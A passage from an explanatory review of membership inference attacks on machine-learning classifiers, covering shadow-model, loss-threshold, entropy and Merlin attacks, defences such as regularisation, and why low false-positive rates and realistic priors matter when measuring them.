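The Amazon model with the larger gap leaked more than the other Amazon model. But Google's model leaked the most, even though its gap was the smallest in the table. Shokri and colleagues write that it was less overfitted than "one of" the Amazon models, but by their figures it was less overfitted than both, which makes their case slightly stronger. They infer that a model's type and structure also affect how much it remembers. They urge the companies to consider leakage as well as accuracy when their systems choose a model for a customer, and to warn customers about the risk.

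The comparison is good evidence that the accuracy gap doesn't fully measure risk. It is weaker evidence that something other than overfitting is at work, because the gap only reflects whether the top class is right. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for training customers and 0.5 for new ones. Its accuracy may be the same for both groups, but an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell them apart. Most people would call that overfitting too. Google's model may have been overfitted more in its confidence than in its accuracy, but there is no way to check because Google never disclosed what kind of model it had built. Yeom and colleagues add in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that it is not immediately clear why the attack works, because it learns its own rule for separating members from non-members.

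A neural network that the researchers trained on the same purchases had the smallest gap between its accuracy on training records (0.830) and on new ones (0.670). It classified new customers slightly better than Google's model, and the attack on it was less precise.

### Which defences worked?

Shokri and colleagues tested four defences on two neural networks of their own, one for purchases and one for hospital stays, each with 100 classes. Three of the defences change only the output:

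- **Fewer classes.** The model reports only the *k* most likely classes, or only the name of the top class without its probability.
- **Rounding.** The model rounds each probability to *d* decimal digits.
- **Higher temperature.** A neural network first computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number *t*, the temperature, evens out the probabilities. With three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 5 they become 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The top class stays the same, so the model's accuracy does too.

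The remaining defence, L2 regularisation, changes the training by adding the sum of the squared parameters, multiplied by a factor λ, to the loss being minimised. In the table, "attack accuracy" is balanced accuracy.

| Defence | Purchases: test accuracy | Purchases: attack accuracy | Hospital: test accuracy | Hospital: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Top 3 classes | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
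| Top class with its probability | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Top class, name only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Rounding to 3 digits | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Rounding to 1 digit | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Temperature 5 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Temperature 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| L2, λ = 0.0001 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| L2, λ = 0.0005 | not tested | not tested | 0.57 | 0.73 |
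| L2, λ = 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| L2, λ = 0.005 | not tested | not tested | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| L2, λ = 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not tested | not tested |

Hiding or blurring the smaller probabilities barely weakened the attack. On the purchase data, it lost only three percentage points when the model reported a single class and its probability, so most of the signal must be in that probability.

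When the model returned only the name of the top class, the attack still reached 0.66 on purchases. Shokri and colleagues explain this by saying that the target mislabels members and non-members in different ways, assigning them to different wrong classes. For the purchase data there is a simpler explanation. Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe a baseline they call the gap attack, which flags a record as a member whenever the target classifies it correctly. Its balanced accuracy is

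$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

If the purchase model classified essentially all of its training customers correctly, this gives 0.5 + 0.34/2 = 0.67, almost exactly what the attack achieved. The errors match too. With a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.99, the attack flagged about 66% of the non-members, the same as the share of new customers that the target classified correctly. On the hospital data, the attack flagged about 46% of the non-members, while the target classified 55% of new patients correctly. The attack therefore used more than whether the target classified a patient correctly, so the explanation that Shokri and colleagues give could apply there.

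Regularisation was the only defence that also improved the model. On the purchase data, a λ of 0.001 raised test accuracy from 0.66 to 0.72 and cut the attack's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.77. On the hospital data, the same value cut the attack's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.66 and slightly raised test accuracy. A stronger penalty reduced the attack almost to chance but also lowered test accuracy, most severely on the hospital data, where it fell to 0.35.

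Shokri and colleagues describe their attack as robust against these defences, which is fair for the ones that only alter the output. The regularisation results also suggest that the undefended networks were poorly tuned, because an owner who cared only about accuracy would have picked a λ of 0.001 for the purchase model, which also made it leak less. Jebreel and colleagues use the regularised models when they summarise the original experiments, so they list a precision of 73% for purchases and 69% for hospital stays. Their review therefore gives 73% for purchases where the original introduction gives 94%, for what looks like the same attack on the same data.

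Salem and colleagues had similar success with dropout, which deletes a random share of a network's connections at each training step. On CIFAR-100 it lowered their attack's precision from 0.95 to 0.61, while the target model's accuracy fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. Shokri and colleagues also discussed differential privacy, a way of training that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. They expected it to stop attacks like theirs, possibly with a considerable loss of accuracy, but did not test it.

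## How much of the attack's success is plain overfitting?

Shokri and colleagues got their best results against models that classified nearly all of their training records correctly but many new records wrongly. The gap attack, or correctness rule, uses that difference without shadow models or probabilities. Yeom and colleagues analysed it in 2017, along with a stronger rule based on the loss. Each needs only one query per record, so they are a natural baseline for an attack that needs up to 100 extra models.

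### The correctness rule

Suppose a model correctly classifies a share *a*<sub>train</sub> of its training records and a share *a*<sub>test</sub> of new records. The correctness rule flags a record as a training member if the model classifies it correctly, so its TPR is *a*<sub>train</sub> and its FPR is *a*<sub>test</sub>. Yeom and colleagues measure an attack by its membership advantage, the TPR minus the FPR. For this rule, the advantage is the accuracy gap, *a*<sub>train</sub> − *a*<sub>test</sub>.

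The rule correctly classifies a share *a*<sub>train</sub> of members and 1 − *a*<sub>test</sub> of non-members. The average of these two shares is the balanced accuracy that Choquette-Choo and colleagues state, one half plus half the gap between training and test accuracy.

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a_{\text{train}}}{a_{\text{train}} + a_{\text{test}}}$$

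Guessing that a record was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly would have a balanced accuracy of 0.67 and a precision of 0.60 on Google's 100-class purchase model. Shokri and colleagues do not give a training accuracy for the CIFAR-100 model with the most training data. If it was close to 1, as expected of a heavily overfitted network, the same rule would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.9 and a precision of 0.83. The shadow-model attack had a median precision of 0.97 on that model, so an attacker who saw only the predicted class could have achieved most of its improvement over a coin flip.

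The same calculation works for every model that Google's service built:

| Data | Classes | Precision of the correctness rule (calculated) | Precision of the shadow-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.515 | 0.517 |
| Locations | 30 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 0.564 | 0.657 |
| Purchases | 2 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Purchases | 10 | 0.536 | 0.550 |
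| Purchases | 20 | 0.561 | 0.590 |
| Purchases | 50 | 0.591 | 0.860 |
| Purchases | 100 | 0.603 | 0.935 |

The attack added almost nothing on the Adult and MNIST models or on the purchase models with up to 20 classes, but it added a great deal on the purchase models with 50 and 100 classes. The output probabilities of those two models must have held information that the accuracy gap does not capture.

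The correctness rule also has no threshold that can be tightened to lower its FPR, which always equals the model's test accuracy. Against a model that classifies 95% of new records correctly, the rule flags 95% of non-members as members.

Yeom and colleagues prove a more general result for any loss with a fixed maximum *B*. If the attacker answers "non-member" with a probability equal to the record's loss divided by *B*, its advantage is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, divided by *B*. When the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, this attack is the correctness rule.

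### The LOSS attack

The correctness rule treats a record that the model barely gets right the same as one whose correct class gets a probability of 0.999. The LOSS attack separates them by flagging every record whose loss is below a single threshold. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the target's average training loss, which developers often publish. If that loss is 0.1, the attack flags every record whose correct class gets a probability above about 0.905.

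Yeom and colleagues tested their loss-threshold attack on image networks the same size as those Shokri and colleagues used. Its precision was 0.505 on MNIST, compared with 0.517 for the shadow-model attack; 0.694 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.72 to 0.74; and 0.874 on CIFAR-100, compared with over 0.99. Recall was above 0.99 for both attacks. Because the loss-threshold attack labels a record a member when its loss is below the training average, more than 99% of members must have had below-average loss. This is only possible if a few training records with very large losses pulled the average up.

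The same idea works on models that predict a number, such as the weekly dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Suppose the prediction errors follow a bell curve that is twice as wide for new patients as for patients in the training set. The attacker flags as a member anyone whose error is below one standard deviation of the training errors. This flags 68% of members and 38% of non-members, an advantage of 0.30. In tests on linear models and decision trees, the measured advantage matched the theory when the attacker knew the width of both curves. An attacker who knew only the training error did much better than predicted, because real training errors cluster more tightly around zero than they would in a bell curve.

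### What does the learned attack model add?

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2020) compared the published attacks on the same targets, using 50 shadow models. The table gives balanced accuracy, calculated from the advantages reported in the paper. The paper defines advantage as balanced accuracy minus one half, so its values are half as large as they would be under Yeom and colleagues' definition.

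| Data | Correctness rule | Shadow-model attack | LOSS attack | Cut-off on the correct class's probability, tuned on shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 63.8% | 65.6% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 83.2% |
| Hospital stays | 64.3% | 66.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 60.1% | 60.6% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| MNIST | 51.0% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% |

The learned attack never beat a plain cut-off, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than the correctness rule. The two cut-offs are nearly the same attack, since the loss depends only on the correct class's probability. Li and colleagues conclude that the rest of the prediction vector does not help the attack.

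They also conclude that no attack does much better than the correctness rule. Apart from MNIST, where every attack nearly failed, the best advantage was always less than 1.5 times that of the rule. This does not hold for all models. On Google's purchase model, the shadow-model attack had an advantage of about 0.92 and the correctness rule 0.34, a ratio of 2.7. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar ratio on a CIFAR-100 network with 100% training accuracy and 83% test accuracy. The correctness rule was right 58.5% of the time and a cut-off on the correct class's probability 73.7%, which correspond to advantages of 0.17 and 0.47.

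An attack can beat the correctness rule only by telling members from non-members among the records the model classifies correctly, or among those it gets wrong. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) reports that in a single network, members and non-members within each group usually have similar confidence values. Combining several networks into an ensemble makes these values differ more, and confidence-based attacks then do much better than the rule.

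There is also a theoretical reason to expect the loss to be enough. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) show in *White-box vs Black-box* that, under a few assumptions about the distribution of a trained model's parameters, the best possible attack depends only on the loss, so access to the parameters would add nothing. They do not show that one threshold for all records is the best use of the loss, and they describe the existing attacks as coarser approximations of the optimal one. Song and Mittal's tests only partly support the theory. An attack that used the parameters beat their black-box rules by less than one percentage point on hospital stays and CIFAR-100, but by about six points on purchases.

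### Doing without the attacker's resources

Salem and colleagues removed the requirements of the shadow-model attack one at a time. One shadow model did about as well as ten. An attacker who didn't know the target model's type could pool shadow models of several types. This worked as well as knowing the type against neural networks and logistic regression, but against random forests precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94 and recall from 1.0 to 0.93.

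They then dropped the need for similar data by training the shadow model on one dataset and attacking a target trained on another, which could be of an entirely different kind. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts gave a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93 against a CIFAR-100 image model, almost as good as the 0.95 for both with CIFAR-100 shadow data. On Google's service, shadow data about locations gave a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78 against the purchase model.

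The attack can transfer between datasets because the attack model sees only the three highest probabilities. An overfitted model tends to give members one probability near 1 and two near 0, whether it classifies photographs or newsgroup posts, so a boundary learned on one carries over to the other. The transfer failed between MNIST and the purchase data with 10 classes, where members and non-members did not form separate clusters.

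Their last attack uses no shadow model. It flags a record as a member if the highest class probability in the target's output is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker queries the target with 1,000 random records, such as images of noise, which are almost certainly non-members. Setting the threshold so that 10% of these records exceed it worked well on most datasets. The attack was only slightly weaker than the other two, mainly in precision, though it did poorly on some data, such as the 10-class purchase data. No fixed threshold, such as 50%, worked on every dataset.

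Because this attack ignores the true class, it also flags non-members that the model confidently puts in the wrong class. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, its balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.1%, well below the correctness rule's 80.8%.

Salem and colleagues' strong results also came from badly overfitted targets. Their CIFAR-100 model had an accuracy gap of 78 percentage points, enough for the correctness rule to reach a precision of about 0.82. On the Adult data, where the gap was 2 points, their attack's precision was about 0.5. When they trained models on the location and purchase data for 10 to 100 passes, the attack improved with more passes.

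### Modified entropy and a threshold for each class

Song and Mittal argued that researchers were underestimating the risk by testing only learned attack models, which can fail because of poor settings. They proposed a set of simple rules to run alongside them. One rule flags a record if the entropy of its prediction vector is low, meaning that the model is sure of its answer. Its flaw is that a model can be sure and wrong. They therefore modified the entropy to take the true class *y* into account:

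$$\text{Mentr}(p, y) = -(1 - p_y)\log p_y - \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \log(1 - p_i)$$

If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the ordinary entropy is 0.11 whichever class is correct. The modified entropy is 0.0006 if the first class is correct and 8.4 if the second is. The attacker flags records with low modified entropy as members.

They also set a separate threshold for each class, for the same reason that Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each. The attacker picks the threshold that best separates a shadow model's training records from its unseen ones. On the hospital data, using separate thresholds raised the accuracy of the probability rule from 64.7% to 67.8%. Across all the rules and models they compared, the gain was about 1 to 4 percentage points.

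| Target | Training / test accuracy | Correctness rule | Earlier learned attack | Correct class's probability | Entropy | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 99.8% / 80.9% | 59.5% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Hospital stays, network A | 81.0% / 52.3% | 64.4% | 63.0% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.7% |
| Hospital stays, network B | 99.95% / 51.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% | 79.0% | 66.6% | 79.4% |
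| Locations | 100% / 60.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% / 83.0% | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |

Modified entropy always beat ordinary entropy, but it clearly beat the correct class's probability only on the location data. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the true class. The learned attack was still the best on the location data, by three points, so it is worth keeping in an audit.

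The simple rules also exposed weak defences. MemGuard adds noise to the probabilities without changing the top class, and the MemGuard paper had reported attack accuracies of about 50%. On network B, the correctness rule still reached 74.2%, the same as before the defence, because it ignores the probabilities. Another defence, adversarial regularisation, trains the target to fool a simulated attacker. On purchases, the best simple rule reached 59.5% against this defence and 59.2% against ordinary training stopped early at about the same test accuracy.

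### Is overfitting the only cause?

Yeom and colleagues conclude that overfitting is sufficient for leakage but not necessary. It is sufficient because any gap between training and test accuracy gives the correctness rule an advantage of the same size. But this advantage measures average success, and an attack may still identify few individual members at a low false-positive rate (FPR). In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) ran LiRA on a CIFAR network at several points during training. At one point, training accuracy was 86% and test accuracy was 68.3%, enough for the correctness rule to be right about 59% of the time, but LiRA caught only 0.16% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. By the end of training, the accuracies were 100% and 76.8%, and LiRA caught 18.28% of members at the same FPR.

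To show that overfitting is not necessary for the attack, Yeom and colleagues imagine a dishonest supplier of training software who shares secret keys with the attacker. For each training record, the software uses each key to generate a random-looking input and a random label, and adds the pair to the training data. To test a person's record, the attacker generates the same inputs and checks whether the model returns the matching labels. With ten classes and three keys, a non-member would pass by luck about once in a thousand.

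When this attack was built for image networks, large enough networks gave the attacker an advantage of at least 0.9 on all three image datasets, while test accuracy fell by less than 0.05. On MNIST the gap between training and test accuracy was below 0.02, so the models would have looked safe to anyone checking for overfitting.

The example proves the logical point, but it depends on deliberate sabotage. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, found leakage without sabotage. They searched for records with an unusual influence on the model and identified some of them with high precision, even though the models were not overfitted. In some cases they queried only related records, not the record itself. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) also finds that some training records remain vulnerable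 in models that are not overfitted.

A small generalization gap therefore does not guarantee any limit on an attacker's success, but differential privacy does. Yeom and colleagues prove that if training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, no attacker's advantage can exceed e<sup>ε</sup> − 1. This bound is about 0.105 when ε is 0.1, but when ε is about 0.69 it reaches 1, the largest possible advantage, and so rules out nothing.

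For ordinary training, the accuracy gap is still a useful warning sign. Rahmani and colleagues attacked more than 1,000 networks with the same architecture and training records. The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rose clearly with this gap, which was a better predictor than test accuracy. But the TPR still varied up to tenfold between networks with the same gap, and Carlini and colleagues had found larger differences.

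### What was known by 2021

By about 2021, an auditor could calculate the minimum leakage from two accuracy figures, and could usually match the learned attack with a cut-off taken from one shadow model. Nearly all of the evidence concerned average success on test sets that were half members. Song and Mittal were among those who went beyond average success, with a privacy risk score that estimates the probability that a particular record is a member. The score compares how often a shadow model's members and non-members of the same class have a similar modified entropy. On three purchase models, it was typically within 0.05 to 0.09 of the true share of members, while the outputs of a learned attack model were off by about 0.25.

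Models with similar averages can carry different risks. By flagging only the records with the highest score, an attacker could identify 21.2% of network B's members with a precision of 85.4%. On the undefended purchase model, no member scored above 0.8, and flagging records that scored above 0.7 gave a precision of only 63.4%. Within network B, classes with larger accuracy gaps tended to have higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.94.

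The score still depends on what is typical for a record's class. Two patients who had the same procedure and got the same model output receive the same score, even if one is a textbook case that any model would classify confidently and the other is so unusual that only a model trained on it would. According to Rahmani and colleagues, Sablayrolles and colleagues were the first to propose adjusting for how difficult each record is. Most attacks of the time made no such adjustment, and the usual measures of success did not show whether an attacker could identify even a few members with near certainty.

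## Why can a loss-based attack beat chance and still identify almost nobody?

The LOSS attack flags every record whose loss is below a single threshold as a member. Researchers had mostly tested it on weak target models and judged it by its average success. Carlini and colleagues tested it on a better model and examined which of its guesses were correct. They trained a standard image network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with the usual techniques to reduce overfitting, and held out another 25,000 as non-members. The network correctly classified 92% of new photographs and 100% of its training photographs. Models in earlier studies often made two to five times as many errors.

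The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, better than the 50% expected from chance, but it could not reliably identify members. It treats the records with the lowest loss as the likeliest members. Carlini and colleagues checked the 1% of records with the lowest loss, about 500 photographs, and only 48% were members, which is no better than guessing. The attack correctly classified all of the 1% with the highest loss as non-members.

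### Where the correct guesses come from

The network made almost no mistakes on its training photographs but misclassified about 2,000 of the 25,000 new ones. Misclassified photographs tend to have a high loss, so almost all the photographs at the high-loss end of the ranking are non-members. Much of the attack's accuracy comes from correctly labelling these as non-members.

The photographs with the lowest loss are mostly easy ones. Any good network will give a sharp picture of a truck a probability near 1 for "truck", whether or not it trained on that picture. A very low loss is therefore poor evidence that a photograph was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the LOSS attack is strong at inferring non-membership but practically useless at inferring membership.

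Balanced accuracy doesn't show this because it weights false alarms and missed members equally. An attack that identified some members with certainty but revealed little about everyone else could also score 60%, and it would threaten privacy much more. Attackers often care about only one kind of error. For example, someone picking training records out of a set of candidates loses little by missing a few, but every false alarm makes the result less useful.

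Balanced accuracy is also an average over everyone. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Out of 100,000 people, attack A is right about the known 100 and about half of the other 99,900, which makes about 50,050, and attack B is right about the same number. The two have the same balanced accuracy, but only attack A exposes anyone.

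### The case for measuring the TPR at a low FPR

The AUC does not solve the problem because it averages the TPR over all FPRs. More than half of a typical AUC comes from thresholds at which the attack flags over half of the non-members, and no attacker who wants to identify members would use those thresholds. Attack A's AUC is barely above 0.5, lower than the LOSS attack's.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed, very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. On their CIFAR-10 model, the LOSS attack did no better than random guessing at any FPR below 20%, and its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 0%. An older attack by Long and colleagues was less accurate than the LOSS attack (53.5% against 59.5%) but caught more members at low FPRs, so ranking the two by accuracy would mislead anyone worried about exposure.

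They also recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, FPRs below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the plot's width, so an attack like A is indistinguishable from the diagonal. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold step has the same width, so the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as easy to read as the range from 10% to 100%. Researchers who look for rare events in other areas of computer security already worked this way.

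A practical drawback of the recommendation is that low rates are hard to measure. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 25 false alarms, and an FPR of 0.001% to 0.25. Measuring the lower rate takes a larger test set or many target models. Readers also can't calculate such low rates from precision and recall reported to two or three digits. Carlini and colleagues note that Shokri and colleagues often report a recall of "almost 1", which could mean 0.999 or 1.0, and that the precision and recall in other papers correspond to FPRs between 3% and 40%.

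*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a growing consensus that average accuracy is not a meaningful measure of an attack's success. Of the four attacks it evaluated, only LiRA and one other recent method succeeded at low false-positive rates.

### What happens when members are rare

The second part of the criticism is that the usual test set is half members and half non-members, unlike the pool a real attacker searches. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, where the training set might be the patients admitted with symptoms and the non-members everyone else in the district. They therefore replaced the fair coin in the security game with one that comes up "member" with probability *p*, the prior.

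The effect on precision follows from counting. Suppose the attacker tests *N* records, of which *pN* are members and (1 − *p*)*N* are not. The attack flags *pN* × TPR members and (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR non-members. Dividing the flagged members by all the flagged records gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

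The same relation is easier to reason with in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The odds that a flagged record is a member equal the odds before the attack multiplied by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. The attack changes the odds only through this ratio, which an attacker can raise only by choosing a better attack or threshold.

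Shokri and colleagues tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so the false positive rate equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision. For the Google model that sorts shoppers into 100 styles, this gives 0.994 × 0.065 / 0.935, or about 6.9%. The table applies the formula to four of their attacks.

| Target model | TPR | FPR (calculated) | Precision at a 50% prior | At a 10% prior | At a 1% prior |
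|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, Google | 99.4% | 6.9% | 93.5% | 62% | 13% |
| Purchases, Google, with synthesised shadow data | 52.6% | 6.1% | 89.6% | 49% | 8% |
| Hospital stays, neural network | 95% | 28% | 77% | 27% | 3% |
| Locations, Google | 98% | 47% | 67.8% | 19% | 2% |

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 patients against the hospital network, which was trained on 100 of them. The attack flags 95 of the 100, but it also flags about 2,800 of the other 9,900, so about 97% of the patients it flags were not in the training data. The purchase attack is much better, but if 1% of the customers tested were in the training data, about seven in eight of those it flags would still be false positives.

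Balanced measures don't show how precision falls when most records are non-members. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a case in which an attack with a false positive rate of 1% has an advantage of 0.98, nearly the maximum. If non-members outnumber members by 100 to one, only about half of the records the attack flags are members.

Jebreel and colleagues propose that an attack should reach a precision of at least 95% at a prior of 10%, so that a person it identifies as a member cannot plausibly deny membership. By the odds formula, this requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack would have to identify about 17% of the members. The purchase attack's ratio is about 14 and the hospital attack's about 3. At a prior of 1%, the required ratio rises to nearly 1,900. The threshold is strict and somewhat arbitrary, but it shows why a low FPR matters so much. Even an attack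 that identifies every member needs an FPR below 0.6% to meet it at a 10% prior.

With a 10% prior, the LOSS attack on Carlini and colleagues' model has a precision of at most 36% at any threshold, and probably well below that. At FPRs below 20%, its TPR is no higher than its FPR, so the ratio of TPR to FPR is at most 1. At FPRs of 20% or more, the ratio is at most 5 because the TPR cannot exceed 100%.

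### A test set full of members

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, found published results with the opposite imbalance. The CIFAR datasets come with 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, and many researchers evaluated their attacks on all of them. This gave them five members for every non-member, so an attack that labeled every photograph a member would have a precision of 83%.

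Rezaei and Liu reproduced a published attack on three CIFAR-100 networks and obtained precisions of 87% to 92%. They then calculated the FPR, which none of the papers they examined had reported. It was 39% for the most overfitted network and about 65% for the other two. To show how much the test set mattered, they took the attack on one of the networks and changed only the proportion of members:

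| Members to non-members | Precision of the attack | Precision of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 to 1 | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| 1 to 5 | 21.4% | 16.7% |

The attack's true-positive rate stayed at about 88% and its false-positive rate at about 64% throughout. Its precision was never more than eight percentage points higher than if it had flagged every example as a member.

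They then tested whether a stronger attacker could do better. They gave the attacker the network's parameters and the membership status of up to 80% of the records, far more than shadow models can provide. They used networks that other people had trained, so that their own training choices could not bias the results. On two standard ImageNet networks, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the attack's balanced accuracy was 50% and 51%.

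Networks are almost as confident about non-members as about members when they classify both correctly. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94% test accuracy, the average confidence for correctly classified photographs was 99.1% for members and 98.0% for non-members. The attack's balanced accuracy on these photographs was 52%, and it wrongly flagged 92% of the non-members as members. It did better on misclassified photographs, but well-trained networks misclassify few of their training records. One CIFAR-100 network got only ten training photographs wrong, so a misclassified photograph was probably a non-member, and the attack was again reliable mainly at recognising non-members.

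Other signals, such as a record's distance from the boundary between two classes, helped little. Gradients, which measure how sharply the loss changes when the input or the parameters change, were the clearest exception. On the best CIFAR-100 network, an attack using gradients correctly judged the membership of about 70% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly, with an FPR of 6% to 8%. The attack needs access to the parameters, and its FPR is still too high for finding members when they are rare.

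Rezaei and Liu limit their conclusions to ordinary image classifiers, excluding generative models and models whose training someone has manipulated, and they accept that outliers may be more exposed. They also looked for attacks that combined high accuracy with a low FPR, and report that moving the threshold to lower the FPR also lowered accuracy. An attacker like A would accept that loss of accuracy, so the results are good evidence that these attacks cannot sort members from non-members in bulk, but weaker evidence that the attacks cannot identify a few members.

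### Confident answers about pictures the model never saw

Networks often give probabilities near 1 even when they are wrong, which is called overconfidence. In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) attribute the false alarms to this. They trained three networks on 12,500 CIFAR-10 photographs each and a fourth to recognise dog breeds. Against each network they ran three attacks in the style of Salem and colleagues, with one shadow model. The first attack used the highest probability in the prediction vector, the second used the vector's entropy, and the third used the three highest probabilities.

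On CIFAR-10, the attacks flagged 80% to 100% of the members, but also 45% to 60% of the non-members. On the dog network, the network's highest predicted probability averaged 0.998 for the non-members that the attacks flagged and about 0.76 for the non-members they didn't flag. The attacks were mostly detecting confidence, and the network was confident about many dog images outside its training set.

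Hintersdorf and colleagues then tested pictures from other sources, which the networks could not have trained on. The attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks flagged more than a third of the photographs from STL-10, a collection with similar content, as well as some pictures of house numbers and some images of random noise. Computer-generated pictures in the style of the training data were also wrongly flagged, and a generator can produce an unlimited number of those. Hintersdorf and colleagues prove that, for networks that use a common component called ReLU, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the highest probability towards 1, which is enough to make such an attack flag it.

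Some of these tests are harder than what a real attacker would face. An attacker interested in Maya's purchases has no reason to test an image of noise, and the security game draws the non-member from the same population as the training set. The attacks, like those of Salem and colleagues, also ignored the true class, and one of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 31% of new photographs. An attack that uses the true class, such as the LOSS attack, would not flag the photographs that the network confidently misclassified, although it still flags easy non-members. The results matter more for someone using membership inference in court to show that a company trained on stolen data, because the company could produce any number of false positives.

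Their most useful result for model owners is that label smoothing can make members easier to identify. This method trains the network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 1, which makes its confidence match its accuracy more closely. On the dog network, it raised test accuracy from 60% to 65% and slightly narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so by the rule of thumb about overfitting, the network should have leaked less. But the FPR of the highest-probability attack fell from 39% to 24% and its precision rose from 68% to 77%, while its recall hardly changed. The network had become less confident on unfamiliar dogs but stayed confident on its training data, so overconfidence no longer hid the members as well.

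### Can an attacker choose a better threshold?

Jayaraman and colleagues studied attackers who aim for precision. In their procedure, the attacker trains a model on similar data, runs the attack on that model, and picks the threshold that catches the most members without exceeding a chosen false positive rate, then uses that threshold on the target model. The procedure works for any attack that gives each record a score.

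They applied it to neural networks trained on 10,000 records each, from four datasets. One was an enlarged version of the purchase data with about 300,000 customers, and another held 420,000 Reuters news articles in 52 classes. These two datasets had enough records to test with ten non-members for every member. All the networks were clearly overfitted. Those trained on purchases and news articles had training accuracies of 100%, but test accuracies of only 71% and 84%.

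On these data, the LOSS attack could not flag anyone without a high false-positive rate (FPR). On purchases, an average of 959 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, because the network's probability for the correct class was so close to 1 that the computer rounded it to 1. No threshold can separate these non-members from members who also have zero loss, so the lowest FPR at which the attack flags anyone is about 10%. Its best precision, 73%, came at an FPR of about 35%. On news articles, about 3,500 non-members had zero loss, and the best precision was 58%. Setting a separate threshold for each class, as Song and Mittal do, raised the best precision to 93% on news articles but made almost no difference on purchases.

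#### Merlin and Morgan

Jayaraman and colleagues designed an attack called Merlin that looks at the loss around a record instead of the loss itself. An overfitted model has adjusted its parameters to fit each training record closely, so the record tends to sit at the bottom of a small dip, and almost any change to it raises the loss. For a non-member, a small change should be about as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The attack works as follows:

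1. Query the target with the record and calculate its loss.
2. Add a small amount of random noise to every feature, query again, and note whether the loss went up.
3. Repeat step 2 for a total of 100 noisy copies.
4. Flag the record as a member if the share of copies with a higher loss reaches a threshold.

Merlin adds random noise to a record 100 times and measures the share of noisy copies whose loss is higher than the original's. On purchase records, this share averaged 0.57 for members and 0.52 for non-members, so Merlin does poorly on the average customer. But at a threshold of 0.88, its precision was 93%. It needs 101 queries per record and depends on the model fitting its training data closely. On a CIFAR-100 network that classified only 48% of its training photographs correctly, it hardly beat the LOSS attack.

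A combined attack, Morgan, flags a record only if the Merlin share is high and the loss is low but not extremely low. On purchases, the loss had to lie between 0.000034 and 0.0006. The lower limit removes the easy records that filled the bottom 1% in Carlini and colleagues' experiment.

The table gives the highest precision each attack reached as non-members became more common. The last row of each group corresponds to a prior of about 9%.

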